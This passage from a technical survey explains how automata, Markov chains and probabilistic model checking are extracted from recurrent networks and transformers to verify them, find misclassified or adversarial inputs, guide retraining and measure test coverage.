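The methods described so far treat a network as a classifier that reads symbols from a small alphabet and outputs yes or no. The online shop had three symbols and the file-system logs had 29. Many recurrent networks instead read words from a large vocabulary or measurements from a sensor, and many output probabilities.

### How the query table grows

For every state it finds, L* needs a word that leads there and every extension of that word by one symbol. With m states and s symbols, its table has at least 1 + ms rows, and each row needs a query for every column. In a five-symbol example from *Learning Regular Languages over Large Ordered Alphabets* (Mens and Maler, 2015), the table starts with 6 rows and grows to 11 with the second state. For a film-review network with a vocabulary of 20,995 words, a ten-state automaton needs at least 209,951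 rows. Dong, Wang and colleagues ran the L*-based method of Weiss and colleagues on such a network in *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (2020), and it did not finish within 400 seconds.

If the input at each step is a 32-bit number, the alphabet has about 4.3 billion symbols, too many for L* to fill even its first table. Mens and Maler therefore learn symbolic automata, in which each state divides the alphabet into a few subsets, such as "below 10" and "10 or more", with one transition for each. The amount of work needed for learning then no longer depends on the size of the alphabet. But each transition covers many values, of which the learner has tested only some, and a counterexample may only move the boundary between two intervals. If a network treats a narrow range of values differently and no test falls in that range, the automaton will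 not include the difference.

### Intervals on the transitions

*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* also labels transitions with ranges of values, but builds the automaton from recorded runs, without queries. If the inputs are vectors, a label is a box with one interval per coordinate. The user first divides the possible inputs into classes, for example negative and non-negative numbers. Each label must stay within one class, and two states can have at most one transition per class between them.

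A recorded run lists the input, the hidden vector and whether the network accepts at every step. The algorithm first arranges the runs in a tree. From the current state, it follows the transition for the class of the next input and widens that transition's label just enough to include the input. If there is no such transition, it adds one that leads to a new state. Each state also stores a box around the hidden vectors recorded there and is accepting if the network accepted at that point.

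In one example, four runs start with 1.4, 3.39, 1.9 and 2.3, so they share a first transition labeled [1.4, 3.39]. Two of the runs continue with −1.07 and −3.2 and share a transition labeled [−3.2, −1.07], while the other two continue with 3.56 and 2.29 and reach a different state through [2.29, 3.56]. If two runs pass through the same classes but receive different verdicts, the classes are too coarse and the user has to choose finer ones.

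The algorithm then merges two states if both are accepting or both are rejecting, and the centres of their boxes point in nearly the same direction, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. The finished automaton accepts every recorded word that the network accepted, but it can wrongly accept or reject other words, so it can produce spurious counterexamples and also hide violations. For instance, the tree built from the four runs rejects every word that starts with 0.5, because no label contains that number.

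The experiments used networks trained on the seven Tomita grammars and on seven numeric versions, in which numbers from −10 to 10 replace the two symbols. All 14 automata agreed with their networks on every test word. The automata had one to four states, the same number as the smallest DFA when its dead state is not counted, and took a few seconds to build. These results come from a revised version of the paper, which corrects programming errors in the workshop version.

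However, the numeric languages depend almost entirely on the sign of each number, so once the user splits the inputs at zero, the task is nearly the same as the two-symbol one. For a network trained on real measurements, nobody may know where to put the boundaries. The researchers leave such tasks to future work.

### Comparing inputs with each other

An interval has fixed endpoints, so it cannot express that a price is higher than the previous one. A register automaton can, because it stores input values in a few registers for later comparison. It needs one register, for the previous value, to recognise strictly increasing sequences.

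Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied such automata to recurrent networks in *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*. They trained an LSTM and a transformer on each of 19 tasks. The tasks were seven Tomita-style languages, eleven trend patterns such as "two peaks", and recognising the handwritten digit 1 from the average brightness of each row of pixels. They then learned register automata from the networks' classifications. Their learner makes random changes to an automaton and mostly keeps those that improve its fit to a labelled sample.

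They check robustness, which requires that the verdict on a word v stay the same when v changes by less than a distance δ. Suppose only the last value may change and δ = 1. The automaton for strictly increasing sequences accepts 1, 3, 3.4 but rejects it if the last value drops by 0.4, so the automaton is not robust at this word. It is robust at 1, 3, 5, because the last value would have to drop by 2 before the automaton rejected the word.

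The checker solves this problem exactly for the automaton. There are infinitely many ways to change v, but the checker only has to consider values that occur in v or in the automaton, plus zero and two outer bounds, because the smallest change lies at one of these values or arbitrarily close to it. It builds a finite graph whose nodes record the automaton's state, the position in v and the register contents, and whose edges are weighted by how much each change adds to the distance from v. The shortest path gives the nearest word with the opposite verdict. The running time is polynomial for a fixed number of registers but grows exponentially with that number. The word found can be longer or shorter than v, whereas checkers that analyse a network directly usually fix the length in advance.

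The method could also check other requirements, such as "no value is lower than the first one". The product search from the shop example still works because the languages of these register automata are closed under complement and intersection.

As with DFAs, replaying a counterexample on the network shows whether it is real. Hong and colleagues tested each network with five distance measures, which gave 95 runs for the LSTMs. In 72 of these, the network's classification also changed on the word that the checker found. In 20 runs the automaton passed all tests, and three runs were inconclusive. Across both kinds of network, replay exposed 1,837 spurious counterexamples. A confirmed change in classification can be correct. Replacing one value in an increasing sequence usually makes it non-increasing, so the network should reject it.

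If the automaton passes, the result is less informative about the network. Each round compares the two on 600 new words and allows up to 30 disagreements, which gives 95% confidence that they agree on at least 90% of words from the same distribution. But a run can take ten rounds, which lowers the guaranteed confidence to 50%. Using about 1,060 words per round would restore it to 95%. Hong and colleagues point out that even then, the network's classification may change near a word where the automaton's does not.

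### The probability of reaching a bad state

When a network returns probabilities, a requirement can limit how often something bad may happen. The usual model for such requirements is a Markov chain, which has a finite set of states, a start state and, for every pair of states s and t (possibly the same), a probability P(s, t) of moving from s to t in the next step. For each state s, the probabilities P(s, t) over all t add up to 1, and they depend only on the current state.

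Suppose some states are labelled "bad". The query P=? [F bad] asks for the probability that the chain ever reaches one of them, where F means "eventually", as in LTLf. Let x(s) be this probability starting from state s. It is 1 for a bad state and 0 for a state from which no bad state is reachable. For every other state, it is the average over the next states:

x(s) = Σₜ P(s, t) · x(t).

For example, a start state might lead back to itself with probability 0.2, to a bad state with probability 0.1 and to a harmless final state with probability 0.7. The probability x of eventually reaching the bad state then satisfies x = 0.2x + 0.1, so x = 0.125. Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM solve these equations for large chains.

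Getting a chain that describes the network is difficult. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) adapts L* to networks that predict the next symbol. The algorithm compares the conditional probabilities of continuations after different words and allows for small differences. *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries* (Baumgartner and Verwer, 2024) learns similar automata by querying only the probabilities of whole words. Both methods still depend on queries, and Dong and colleagues report that the 2019 algorithm failed on the large vocabularies of their film reviews.

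### Chains estimated from hidden states

Dong and colleagues avoid the large vocabulary by clustering the hidden states and using the clusters as the alphabet. They run the network on its training texts and replace each text with the sequence of clusters the network visits, followed by the text's label, "positive" or "negative". They arrange these sequences in a tree, count how often each prefix occurs, and merge nodes that end in the same cluster and have similar continuations. The probability of a transition is the fraction of sequences reaching a node that take that transition. If 80 sequences reach a node and 50 continue with cluster a, that transition has probability 50/80 = 0.625.

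To classify a text, one runs the network on it, follows the resulting clusters through the automaton and computes which label the automaton is more likely to reach from there. For one film review, the probabilities were 0.8463 for "positive" and 0.1537 for "negative". Average fidelity was 89% and 96% on two sets of film reviews, compared with 64% and 62% for automata that keep only the most frequent transition. These figures measure how well the automaton interprets the network's hidden states, since it can classify a text only after the network has processed it.

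For verification, the main weakness is that the transition probabilities are estimates with no bound on their error. Suppose the network moves from some state to a bad one once in 1,000 visits. With 500 recorded visits, there is a 61% chance that the data contain no such move, in which case the automaton gives it a probability of zero. Yet a run that visits the state 100 times has a 9.5% chance of reaching the bad state. Merging adds errors if it combines states that behave differently. More data would reduce the estimation error, but only for texts like those in the training set. A path to a bad state is also difficult to replay, because it is a sequence of clusters and there may be no text that makes the network follow it. Other researchers use similar Markov models to measure test coverage, where an estimate may be enough.

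One remedy is to test the computed probability on the real system, though the result is still an estimate. Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga do this in *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (2023) for embedded systems that behave partly at random. They learn a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain in which a controller also chooses inputs, and compute the inputs most likely to produce a given behaviour. They then run the system with these inputs and use a statistical test to see whether the observed frequency contradicts the computed probability. If it does, they look for a run that can correct the model.

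Another solution is to use the automaton in place of the network. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) considers controllers that act on incomplete information. The expected performance of a recurrent network controller can only be estimated by simulation, but the expected performance of a finite-state controller can be computed precisely from a model of the environment. If the finite-state controller is the one in use, there is no need to show that the result also holds for a network.

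### Keeping track of discarded probability

Estimation is unnecessary if the model returns a probability for every possible next symbol. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) use these probabilities directly in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*. They test only transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Their argument just requires a model that generates its output one token (a word or other symbol) at a time, so it would also hold for a recurrent network that does this.

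For one input, their program builds a Markov chain in the form of a tree. Each state is a partial output, and each transition has the probability that the model gives to the next token. Because the full tree would be far too large, the program cuts off branches and sends their probability to one of three final states:

- "Low probability" receives tokens with a probability below 0.5% and partial outputs with a total probability below 0.0001.
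- "Invalid" receives partial outputs that break the required format.
- "Truncated" receives outputs that are still unfinished at the depth limit of 20.

All other branches end in completed outputs, which count as "success". The probabilities of the four outcomes add up to 1.

Let M be the model, D the chain and φ a property of completed outputs. The theorem states that

P_D(φ) ≤ P_M(φ) ≤ P_D(φ) + P_D(low probability) + P_D(invalid) + P_D(truncated).

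The lower bound holds because each completed output in the chain is also a possible output of the model, with the same probability in both. The upper bound covers the case where all the discarded probability would have led to outputs with property φ. If no continuation can make an invalid beginning valid, the "invalid" term can be omitted. The interval needs no confidence level because the program draws no samples.

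For example, a model might plan two steps for making a metal part, under the rule that casting must come before milling or grinding. Its first step is "cast" with probability 0.96 and "grind" with probability 0.03, and the remaining 0.01 is spread over tokens below the threshold. After "cast", it chooses "mill" with probability 0.95 and "grind" with 0.04. After "grind", it chooses "cast" or "mill" with a combined probability of 0.99. In both cases, the program discards the remaining 0.01.

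| Plan | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| cast, mill | 0.96 × 0.95 = 0.9120 | follows the rule |
| cast, grind | 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.0384 | follows the rule |
| grind, then cast or mill | 0.03 × 0.99 = 0.0297 | breaks the rule |
| all others | 0.01 + 0.0096 + 0.0003 = 0.0199 | discarded |

The model therefore follows the rule with a probability between 0.9504 and 0.9703 and breaks it with a probability between 0.0297 and 0.0496. If "grind" had a probability of only 0.004 as the first step, the program would discard that branch. The chain would then show no violations, although about one plan in 250 would start with grinding, so Spieker and colleagues warn that a violation probability of zero in the chain does not rule out violations. The upper bound on the violation probability is the relevant figure here because it includes the discarded plans.

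*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) describes an earlier tool from the same group that also sends the less likely tokens to a final state. The tool's results are exact only for the shortened generation process. The 2026 theorem turns such a result into an interval for the model itself.

The tree describes only one input, so a new input requires a new tree. An automaton extracted from a classifier covers words of any length, but without a guarantee comparable to the tree's.

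### Process plans and molecules

Spieker and colleagues tested a small GPT-2 model that reads six features of a part and writes a sequence of manufacturing operations. There are only 7,840 possible parts. They examined eight versions of the model, trained on different shares of the data, and built a chain for every test part. Each plan had to start with one operation that shapes the part, followed by any refining operations and then any surface finishing.

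| Share of data used for training | Test plans fully correct | Mean probability of "success" | Parts with at least 0.9 probability of a correctly ordered plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 0.128 | 0% |
| 5% | 96.1% | 0.629 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 0.845 | 25.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 0.907 | 57.6% |
| 20% | 100% | 0.922 | 70.5% |
| 30% | 100% | 0.949 | 97.1% |
| 50% | 100% | 0.968 | 100% |
| 70% | 100% | 0.974 | 100% |

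The accuracy figures are for greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most likely token. The last five versions have the same accuracy, but their probabilities of "success" still differ. For the version trained on 70% of the data, the average probability of completing a valid plan is between 0.974 and 1.

The last column uses lower bounds, so a low figure does not prove that a model breaks the rule. From the 10% version onward, the chains contain no wrongly ordered plans. The 15% version misses the 0.9 mark for many parts only because the program discarded too much probability, and it may meet the mark for all of them. Spieker and colleagues identify 30% as the smallest share at which the rule holds for at least 90% of parts, but more precisely it is the smallest share at which they can prove this from their chains.

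The program can narrow the interval by going back and expanding the branches with the most discarded probability. After five rounds of this on 50 parts, the median discarded probability fell from 0.048 to 0.035 for the 30% version, but only from 0.929 to 0.919 for the 1% version, where it is spread over very many branches.

A violation inside the chain, by contrast, is a real output of the model. For the 1% version, the program found a plan that starts with grinding, a finishing operation. The plan has a probability of 0.0035, so greedy decoding never produces it, but random sampling eventually will.

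The second test used a model that writes molecules as strings of characters, with a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. The chains had 13,150 states on average, and each took about eight minutes to build. For 110 of 200 starting strings, the chain contained no chemically valid molecule, and Spieker and colleagues write that the model never produces one for these strings. Their theorem supports a weaker conclusion, because the discarded outputs may include valid molecules. For the other 90 strings, completed outputs accounted for an average of only 0.248 of the probability, so the program could not check outputs carrying about three quarters of it.

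## Finding misclassified and adversarial inputs from disagreements

Many tasks have no written requirement to check a network against. No DFA defines a positive film review, for example, and even for e-mail addresses a developer may have only examples. An extracted automaton can still help find errors, because a word on which it disagrees with the network may be one that the network misclassifies. Disagreements can also lead to adversarial inputs, which the network misclassifies even though they differ only slightly from a word it classifies correctly.

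### Deciding which verdict is wrong

The network and the automaton each classify a word, and the intended rule, which the developers wanted the network to learn, gives the correct classification. If the network and the automaton disagree, the automaton is an inaccurate copy of the network. If the network and the rule disagree, the network has misclassified the word. If the automaton and the rule disagree, the word is a candidate error, and running the network on it shows whether the network misclassifies it too.

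A disagreement between the network and the automaton doesn't show that the network is wrong. Since there are only two possible verdicts, exactly one of the two machines is right, and it may be either. Two words from the e-mail experiment by Weiss and colleagues and one from the online shop show the possible cases:

| Word | Network | Automaton | Intended rule | Which is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
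| 25.net | accepts | rejects | rejects | the network |
| @@y.net | rejects | accepts | rejects | the automaton |
| aeb (add, empty the cart, buy) | accepts | accepts | rejects | both |

The three-state automaton for the shop accepts exactly the same words as the network, so comparing them does not reveal the error in the last row. Both permit a purchase from an empty cart.

To find out which machine is wrong, someone must label the word correctly, either by applying a known rule or by inspecting the word. The comparison reduces this work because a person has to label only the disagreements instead of a whole test set.

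### Exploring the automaton and the hidden states in parallel

To answer L*'s equivalence queries, Weiss and colleagues compare the proposed automaton with a second one built from the network's hidden states. They divide the space of hidden vectors into regions, starting with a single region that contains every vector, and treat each region as one abstract state. The first vector to reach a region represents the whole region. The abstract state accepts if the network accepts at that vector. The vectors that follow it determine the state's transitions.

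The algorithm explores both automata together, starting from the empty word and adding one symbol at a time. For each word, it notes which region the network's hidden vector falls into and which state the L* automaton reaches. L* always proposes a minimal DFA, so if the two automata are equivalent, each region corresponds to exactly one L* state. Two kinds of conflict can show that something is wrong:

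- In a classification conflict, the network and the L* automaton give different verdicts on the current word. The algorithm returns this word to L* as a counterexample.
- In a clustering conflict, two words w₁ and w₂ lead to the same region but to different L* states.

A clustering conflict means that at least one of the automata does not match the network. Because the L* automaton is minimal, there is a suffix s for which it accepts one of w₁s and w₂s and rejects the other. The region automaton classifies both words the same way because w₁ and w₂ share a region. The algorithm runs both words through the network. If the network's output differs from the L* automaton's on either word, that word is a counterexample. If the outputs match on both words, the network classifies w₁s and w₂s differently, so w₁ and w₂ should not share a region. The algorithm then splits the region and starts exploring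 again.

To split a region, Weiss and colleagues train a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points with as wide a margin as possible. Each split adds only one region, which avoids the huge number of regions created by cutting every dimension into bins. The exception is the first split, which cuts the space along the ten dimensions where the vectors differ most and can create 1,024 regions.

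The shop network shows why they need this exception. Suppose L* has proposed the two-state automaton that accepts exactly the words without b. The words λ and b share the only region but lead to different L* states, which is a clustering conflict. The network and the automaton both accept λ and reject b, so the algorithm splits the region. If the split adds only one region, the vectors after a and e may stay in the same region as the one after λ. The algorithm has already explored that region from λ, so it never extends a to ab. It finds no further conflict and accepts the automaton, although the network accepts ab and the automaton rejects it. With a finer first split, the vector after a would probably get its own region, and the next step would find ab.

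Every counterexample the algorithm returns is a real disagreement, because the algorithm has run the word through the network. A match only means that two finite automata agree, and both can be wrong about the network in the same way. This happened in one of the 54 experiments on random regular languages, where the algorithm accepted a two-state automaton for a network trained on a five-state language. The averages for that group of three networks suggest this automaton agreed with its network on only about 80% of random words.

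Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, found more cases of this kind when they applied the same search to transformers, using the activations just before the output layer as the hidden state. They trained the transformers on sequences of 32 symbols and tested them on sequences of 100. For brackets nested at most two deep, the search ended within 0.3 seconds in all three runs and returned the correct automaton. Yet these transformers made their first mistake after 45 symbols on average. The search had stopped before it reached words long enough to show the errors.

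Confirming a match is hard even for networks with fixed-size inputs. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, studies the problem of checking whether rules extracted from such networks hold for them, and proves that most versions of it are co-NP-complete. One counterexample refutes a rule, but no known algorithm can efficiently confirm every true rule.

### Wrong words from networks with perfect scores

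Weiss and colleagues tested the search on networks that looked flawless. Like the e-mail network, two others classified all their training and test words correctly. One had learned words in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, each at least once, with letters scattered among them. The other had learned lists in the JSON data format, with one symbol for each type of item. Each of the three extractions ran for up to 400 seconds and produced these counterexamples, not counting the one supplied at the start:

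| Task | Counterexamples found | Network wrong | Automaton wrong | A word the network wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail addresses | 7 | 3 | 4 | `5x.nem` |
| Digits in order | 14 | 5 | 9 | `aca11` |
| JSON lists | 13 | 8 | 5 | `[S,,` |

The networks were wrong in only 16 of the 34 disagreements, so a disagreement alone does not show that the network made an error. Sixteen errors is still a high yield for networks that had made none on thousands of test words.

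For the digits, L* proposed an automaton identical to the intended rule after 9.5 seconds. The search continued for another 85 seconds and found `aca11`, which the network accepts although it contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. Because the automaton matched the intended rule, the error had to be the network's, and stopping at the first correct automaton would have missed it. All five words that the network wrongly accepted consist of three or four letters followed by 11. But the network correctly rejected `dnm11` and `bzm11`, so its output depends on the letters, which should make no difference.

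The final automaton for this network had 118 states, whereas a DFA for the rule needs only seven. For the JSON lists, the automaton had 441 states instead of six. Since L* adds a state only when the network's classifications require it, an automaton this large is itself a sign that the network has learned something more complicated than the rule.

An automaton can help find errors even if it describes the network badly. The last automaton for the e-mail network had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training words was close to chance. By then the search had found `25.net` and the other two false addresses.

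#### Comparison with random search

Weiss and colleagues also trained two networks on balanced brackets with the letters a to z scattered among them. Both classified all of their roughly 44,700 training words correctly. For comparison, the researchers answered L*'s equivalence queries by random sampling, with up to 1,000 words of each length in increasing order. Both methods had 400 seconds:

| Network | Search method | Counterexamples found | Nesting depth the automaton handles | Agreement with the network on training words |
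|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Parallel exploration | 10 | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | Random words | 2 | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | Parallel exploration | 9 | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | Random words | 3 | 3 | 94.19% |

Most of the counterexamples were balanced words, but the second-to-last one for the GRU was an unbalanced word that the network accepts. Random sampling found no such word, and it found no counterexamples for the e-mail network.

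Random sampling is a weak baseline on these tasks. At most about one in 44 million random seven-symbol words over the e-mail alphabet is a valid address, so random sampling produces almost nothing that resembles one. A fairer test would have made small random changes to valid addresses. The network made no errors on its test set, which included such altered addresses, but 2,000 words without an error are still consistent with an error rate as high as 0.23% at 99% confidence, so testing a few thousand more might have revealed one. Random testing was a stronger baseline in Khmelnitsky and colleagues' experiment on random DFAs.

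Larger data sets do not necessarily remove such errors. Weiss and colleagues cite a study by Gorman and Sproat (2016) of a network that writes out numbers as words. After training on 22 million examples, the network made no errors on 2.2 million validation examples, but it made a few on a separate test set of 240,000.

### Robustness to small edits as language inclusion

Defining an adversarial input requires a measure of the distance between words. The Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two words of equal length differ. The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one word into the other. For a set of words L, the neighbourhood Nᵣ(L) contains every word within distance r of some word in L.

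If L is regular, so is its neighbourhood under either distance. We can show this by adding a counter to a DFA for L with m states. The counter runs from 0 to r and records the edits used so far. When the new machine reads a symbol, it can either follow the DFA's transition for that symbol and leave the counter unchanged, or follow the transition for a different symbol and add 1 for the substitution. For the edit distance, it can also read a symbol without moving (an insertion) or move without reading (a deletion), and each adds 1. The machine accepts a word if some series of choices uses at most r edits and ends in an accepting state of the DFA. It has only m(r + 1) states, and a standard construction turns it into a DFA.

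A DFA can compactly describe the set of words within a given Hamming distance of a word. For example, about 258 billion words lie within distance 5 of a 500-symbol word over a two-letter alphabet, but a DFA with about 3,000 states accepts exactly those words.

Checking robustness then becomes a check of language inclusion. If the network R accepts every word in L, it is robust when it also accepts every word in the neighbourhood Nᵣ(L), that is, when Nᵣ(L) ⊆ L(R). This is a positive specification, so one can check it by inverting the network's outputs and using property-directed verification. If the network rejects every word in L, it is robust when L(R) is contained in the complement of Nᵣ(L). In both cases, a counterexample confirmed by replaying it on the network is an adversarial input.

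Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested this on LSTMs for four tasks:

- words of even length, with the Hamming distance
- words of a's and b's between two c's, where only the a's and b's may change
- the alternating-bit protocol, with a dummy symbol that has no effect, so that the distance is the number of dummies inserted
- an online shop with seven kinds of event, with the same kind of dummy symbol

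All the networks had 100% accuracy. For each network, the researchers took 100 accepted and 100 rejected words and checked neighbourhoods with r from 1 to 5, using ε = δ = 0.01. They compared property-directed verification with two ways of sampling the neighbourhood. One edits the word at random, and the other builds the neighbourhood automaton and draws words from it.

All three methods reported that every network was robust. On the first two tasks, property-directed verification took 15.7 seconds on average, random editing 24.0 and sampling from the automaton 32.5. Sampling was faster for words shorter than 30 symbols and slower for long ones. On the protocol and the shop, property-directed verification took 10 to 20 seconds whatever the word length, while sampling time grew in proportion to length.

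Because no method found an adversarial input, these experiments compare only the methods' speed, not their ability to find errors. The speed comparison also depends on sample size. Random testing again sets its sample size with Hoeffding's inequality and needs 26,492 words, while the first test in the property-directed loop needs only 530.

The definition of robustness is a more serious problem. Khmelnitsky and colleagues call a network robust if the probability that a random word is adversarial is below ε. For a word of 50 symbols over two letters, the whole neighbourhood with r = 5 has a probability of at most about two in a billion, so even a network that misclassified every word in it would count as robust. A statistical bound is informative only if the test words come from the neighbourhood, as they do in the two sampling methods.

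### Edits that change the correct answer

In these four tasks, the permitted edits never change the correct verdict. For example, replacing one letter with another doesn't change whether a word has even length. Under most rules, edits can change the correct verdict. In the shop, the session ab (add a product, then buy) has four neighbours at Hamming distance 1. The cart rule allows aa and ae but forbids eb and bb, so a correct network must give eb and bb a different verdict from ab. Requiring the same verdict on all four would count those correct answers as errors.

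When a DFA A fully describes the intended rule, we can restrict the check to neighbours that keep their class. For accepted words, the condition becomes Nᵣ(L) ∩ L(A) ⊆ L(R), and the left side is still regular.

Wang and colleagues (2018) apply this idea by enumeration. They draw words of 200 symbols that both the network and the DFA classify correctly, and generate all of each word's neighbours at edit distance 1. A neighbour is adversarial if the DFA gives it the same class as the original word and the network does not. Their measure, adversarial accuracy, is the share of original words that have no adversarial neighbour.

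They used Tomita grammars 3, 4 and 7 and left out the other four, because there almost every single edit takes an accepted word out of the language. Grammar 5, for example, requires an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, and any single edit makes at least one of these numbers odd. For each remaining grammar, they ran 30 trials with 100 words from the language and 100 from outside it. On grammar 4, no network had an adversarial neighbour. The other results that differ from 1.00 are in this table:

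| Network | Grammar 3, words in the language | Grammar 3, words outside it | Grammar 7, words in the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplicative integration | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Elman | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| GRU | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| LSTM | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The Elman network's score of 0.04 means that 96% of the words failed, not that the network misclassified 96% of the edited words. A word fails if the network misclassifies even one of its neighbours, and a binary word of 200 symbols has several hundred. If 250 of them keep the word's class, an independent error rate of 1.3% would produce this score. Wang and colleagues trained the networks on much shorter words, and they attribute the low score to the Elman network's failure to generalise to long ones.

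These tests judged the networks against the true DFA for each grammar. Wang and colleagues propose using an extracted DFA when the true one is unknown, but they acknowledge that the test then measures the fidelity of the extracted DFA. Their own results show that extracted DFAs can be unreliable. Only half of 130 extractions from second-order networks trained on grammar 3 produced the correct DFA. When they flipped the labels of four training words in another test, the multiplicative-integration network for grammar 7 remained about 99% accurate, but its extracted automaton agreed with it on only 40% of the test words.

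More recent work on numeric sequences still has no such way to determine the correct classification, so its results do not distinguish errors from correct changes in classification. Hong and colleagues searched for small input changes that alter the classification made by an LSTM or a transformer, with 38 runs for each of five distance measures. A single substitution changed the classification in 35 runs, and a single edit did so in 36.

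With dynamic time warping, a distance that lets one value match several in a row, the verdict changed in all 38 runs, and in 26 of them the distance was zero. The sequences 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 2, 3 have distance zero under this measure, but only the first is strictly increasing, so a network that has learned to accept only strictly increasing sequences must give them different verdicts.

### Retraining on the inputs found

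A developer can add a misclassified word to the training data with its correct label, as Wang and colleagues suggest for future work. If a rule is available, the developer can also use it to label any number of similar words. For the shop, a developer could generate sessions with purchases after one, two or more e's and label them all as forbidden.

*RNNRepair* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence that an abstract model of a recurrent network can guide such retraining. It groups the network's hidden vectors into abstract states and records which states each training example passes through. For a misclassified input, it looks for training examples that pass through similar states. Most of these usually have the label that the network wrongly gave the input. It then takes similar examples with the correct label, makes altered copies, and keeps the copies that resemble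 the misclassified input more closely than the misleading examples do. It adds these copies to the training data, but not the misclassified input itself.

Xie and colleagues tested this on an LSTM that reads images of handwritten digits row by row. They chose 23 images that seven versions of the network had all misclassified, added 161 new training images, and trained 50 networks from scratch for each strategy:

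| Training data | Errors corrected, out of 23 |
|---|---|
| Original data | 1.3 (5.7%) |
| Original data and 161 randomly chosen altered images | 4.3 (18.7%) |
| Original data and 161 images chosen with abstract states | 11.7 (50.9%) |

The researchers also repaired errors that came from single words. In one sentence, a sentiment classifier switched from "positive" to "negative" after the word "lulz", which had never followed that abstract state in training. They inserted such words into correctly labelled training sentences where the network was in the same state. With 35 sentences for each error, this corrected 82% of the selected errors on a set of online comments and 65% on a set of film reviews. Inserting the words into randomly chosen sentences corrected 66% and 48%. With 45 sentences, the advantage on film reviews shrank to about four percentage points.

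These success rates cover only the errors that the researchers tried to correct, and retraining can introduce new ones. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) addresses this problem for a network that classifies images of cars. Its method changes a small number of weights rather than the training data, and the weights are chosen to avoid affecting inputs that the network already classifies correctly. A developer who retrains a recurrent network should therefore test it again on the old test set and on newly generated words of the kind that caused the error.

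Repeatedly finding errors and retraining may not produce a correct network. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) proves that for networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, this cycle may never end if the set of inputs is unbounded. The proof does not cover recurrent networks, but their inputs can have any length, so there is little reason to expect a better guarantee for them. The paper also found that repair was faster when the search stopped at the first violation than when it looked for the worst one. This suits automaton-based search, which returns the first violation it reaches. After each round of retraining, however, the old automaton no longer describes the network, so the search needs a new extraction.

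## Coverage-guided testing with an abstract state model

When testers stop finding errors in a network, either few errors remain or the tests keep exercising the same behaviour. To measure how much of the network's behaviour a test set covers, testers can group the network's hidden vectors into abstract states, as some extraction methods do, and count how many of these states the tests visit. Checking which lines of code the tests run, a common check for ordinary software, is uninformative for a recurrent network because a single short word already runs every line of the program that computes the update function.

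### A model built from recorded runs

Du, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *DeepCruiser*, designed the first such criteria specifically for recurrent networks. They build the state model in four steps:

1. They run the network on its training data and record the hidden vector after every step.
2. They apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the recorded vectors vary most. They keep the first k directions and ignore the rest.
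3. They cut the range of recorded values in each direction into m equal intervals. This gives a grid of mᵏ cells, and all vectors in a cell count as the same abstract state.
4. They count how often the recorded runs move from each cell to each other cell.

This method resembles the early extraction method that cut every dimension into equal bins and produced far too many regions, but it keeps only a few directions, so the grid stays manageable even for a network with thousands of hidden units. Du and colleagues prefer a grid to k-means clustering because the grid takes much less computation on large networks.

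They also group the inputs into classes. For an input class x, the probability of moving from state s to state s' is

Pₓ(s, s') = (recorded steps from s to s' on x) / (recorded steps from s on x).

*DeepStellar* (Du, Xie et al., 2019), the successor to this method, leaves out the inputs and divides the number of steps from s to s' by the total number of steps from s, which gives a Markov chain.

Neither model is a DFA for the network's language. The states are not marked as accepting or rejecting, and a speech recogniser, which outputs text, has no such verdicts to record. The same state and input can lead to several next states, and a missing transition means only that no recorded run took it. The model, which Du and colleagues describe as an over-approximation, over-approximates the recorded runs but not the network, which can behave in ways that it never did on the training data. Checking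 a requirement on the model would therefore prove nothing about the network. The model is useful for tracking which parts of it the tests have covered.

### The coverage formulas

Let S_M be the set of abstract states that the training data visit and S_T the set that the tests visit. Basic state coverage is the share of training states that the tests reach:

state coverage = |S_T ∩ S_M| / |S_M|.

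For example, take a grid with two directions and three intervals in each. Training visits (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (1,2) and (2,2), and the tests visit (0,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (1,0):

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | training and tests | training and tests | neither |
| Row 1 | tests only | training and tests | training only |
| Row 2 | neither | neither | training only |

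The tests reach three of the five training states, so state coverage is 3/5. They also reach (1,0), but that state never occurred in training, so it doesn't count toward this score.

Boundary coverage counts such visits. The distance between two cells is the number of intervals between them, added up over all directions. Let Bᵢ be the set of cells whose nearest training state is i steps away. Then

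n-step boundary coverage = |S_T ∩ (B₁ ∪ … ∪ Bₙ)| / |B₁ ∪ … ∪ Bₙ|.

In the example, the cells (0,2), (1,0) and (2,1) are one step from a training state. The tests visit one of them, so one-step boundary coverage is 1/3. Two-step coverage also counts the remaining cell, (2,0), which is two steps away and which the tests don't visit, so it is 1/4. A test can also produce values outside the range recorded in training. If the grid is extended beyond its edges to include them, six more cells are one step from a training state, and one-step coverage for the same tests falls to 1/9.

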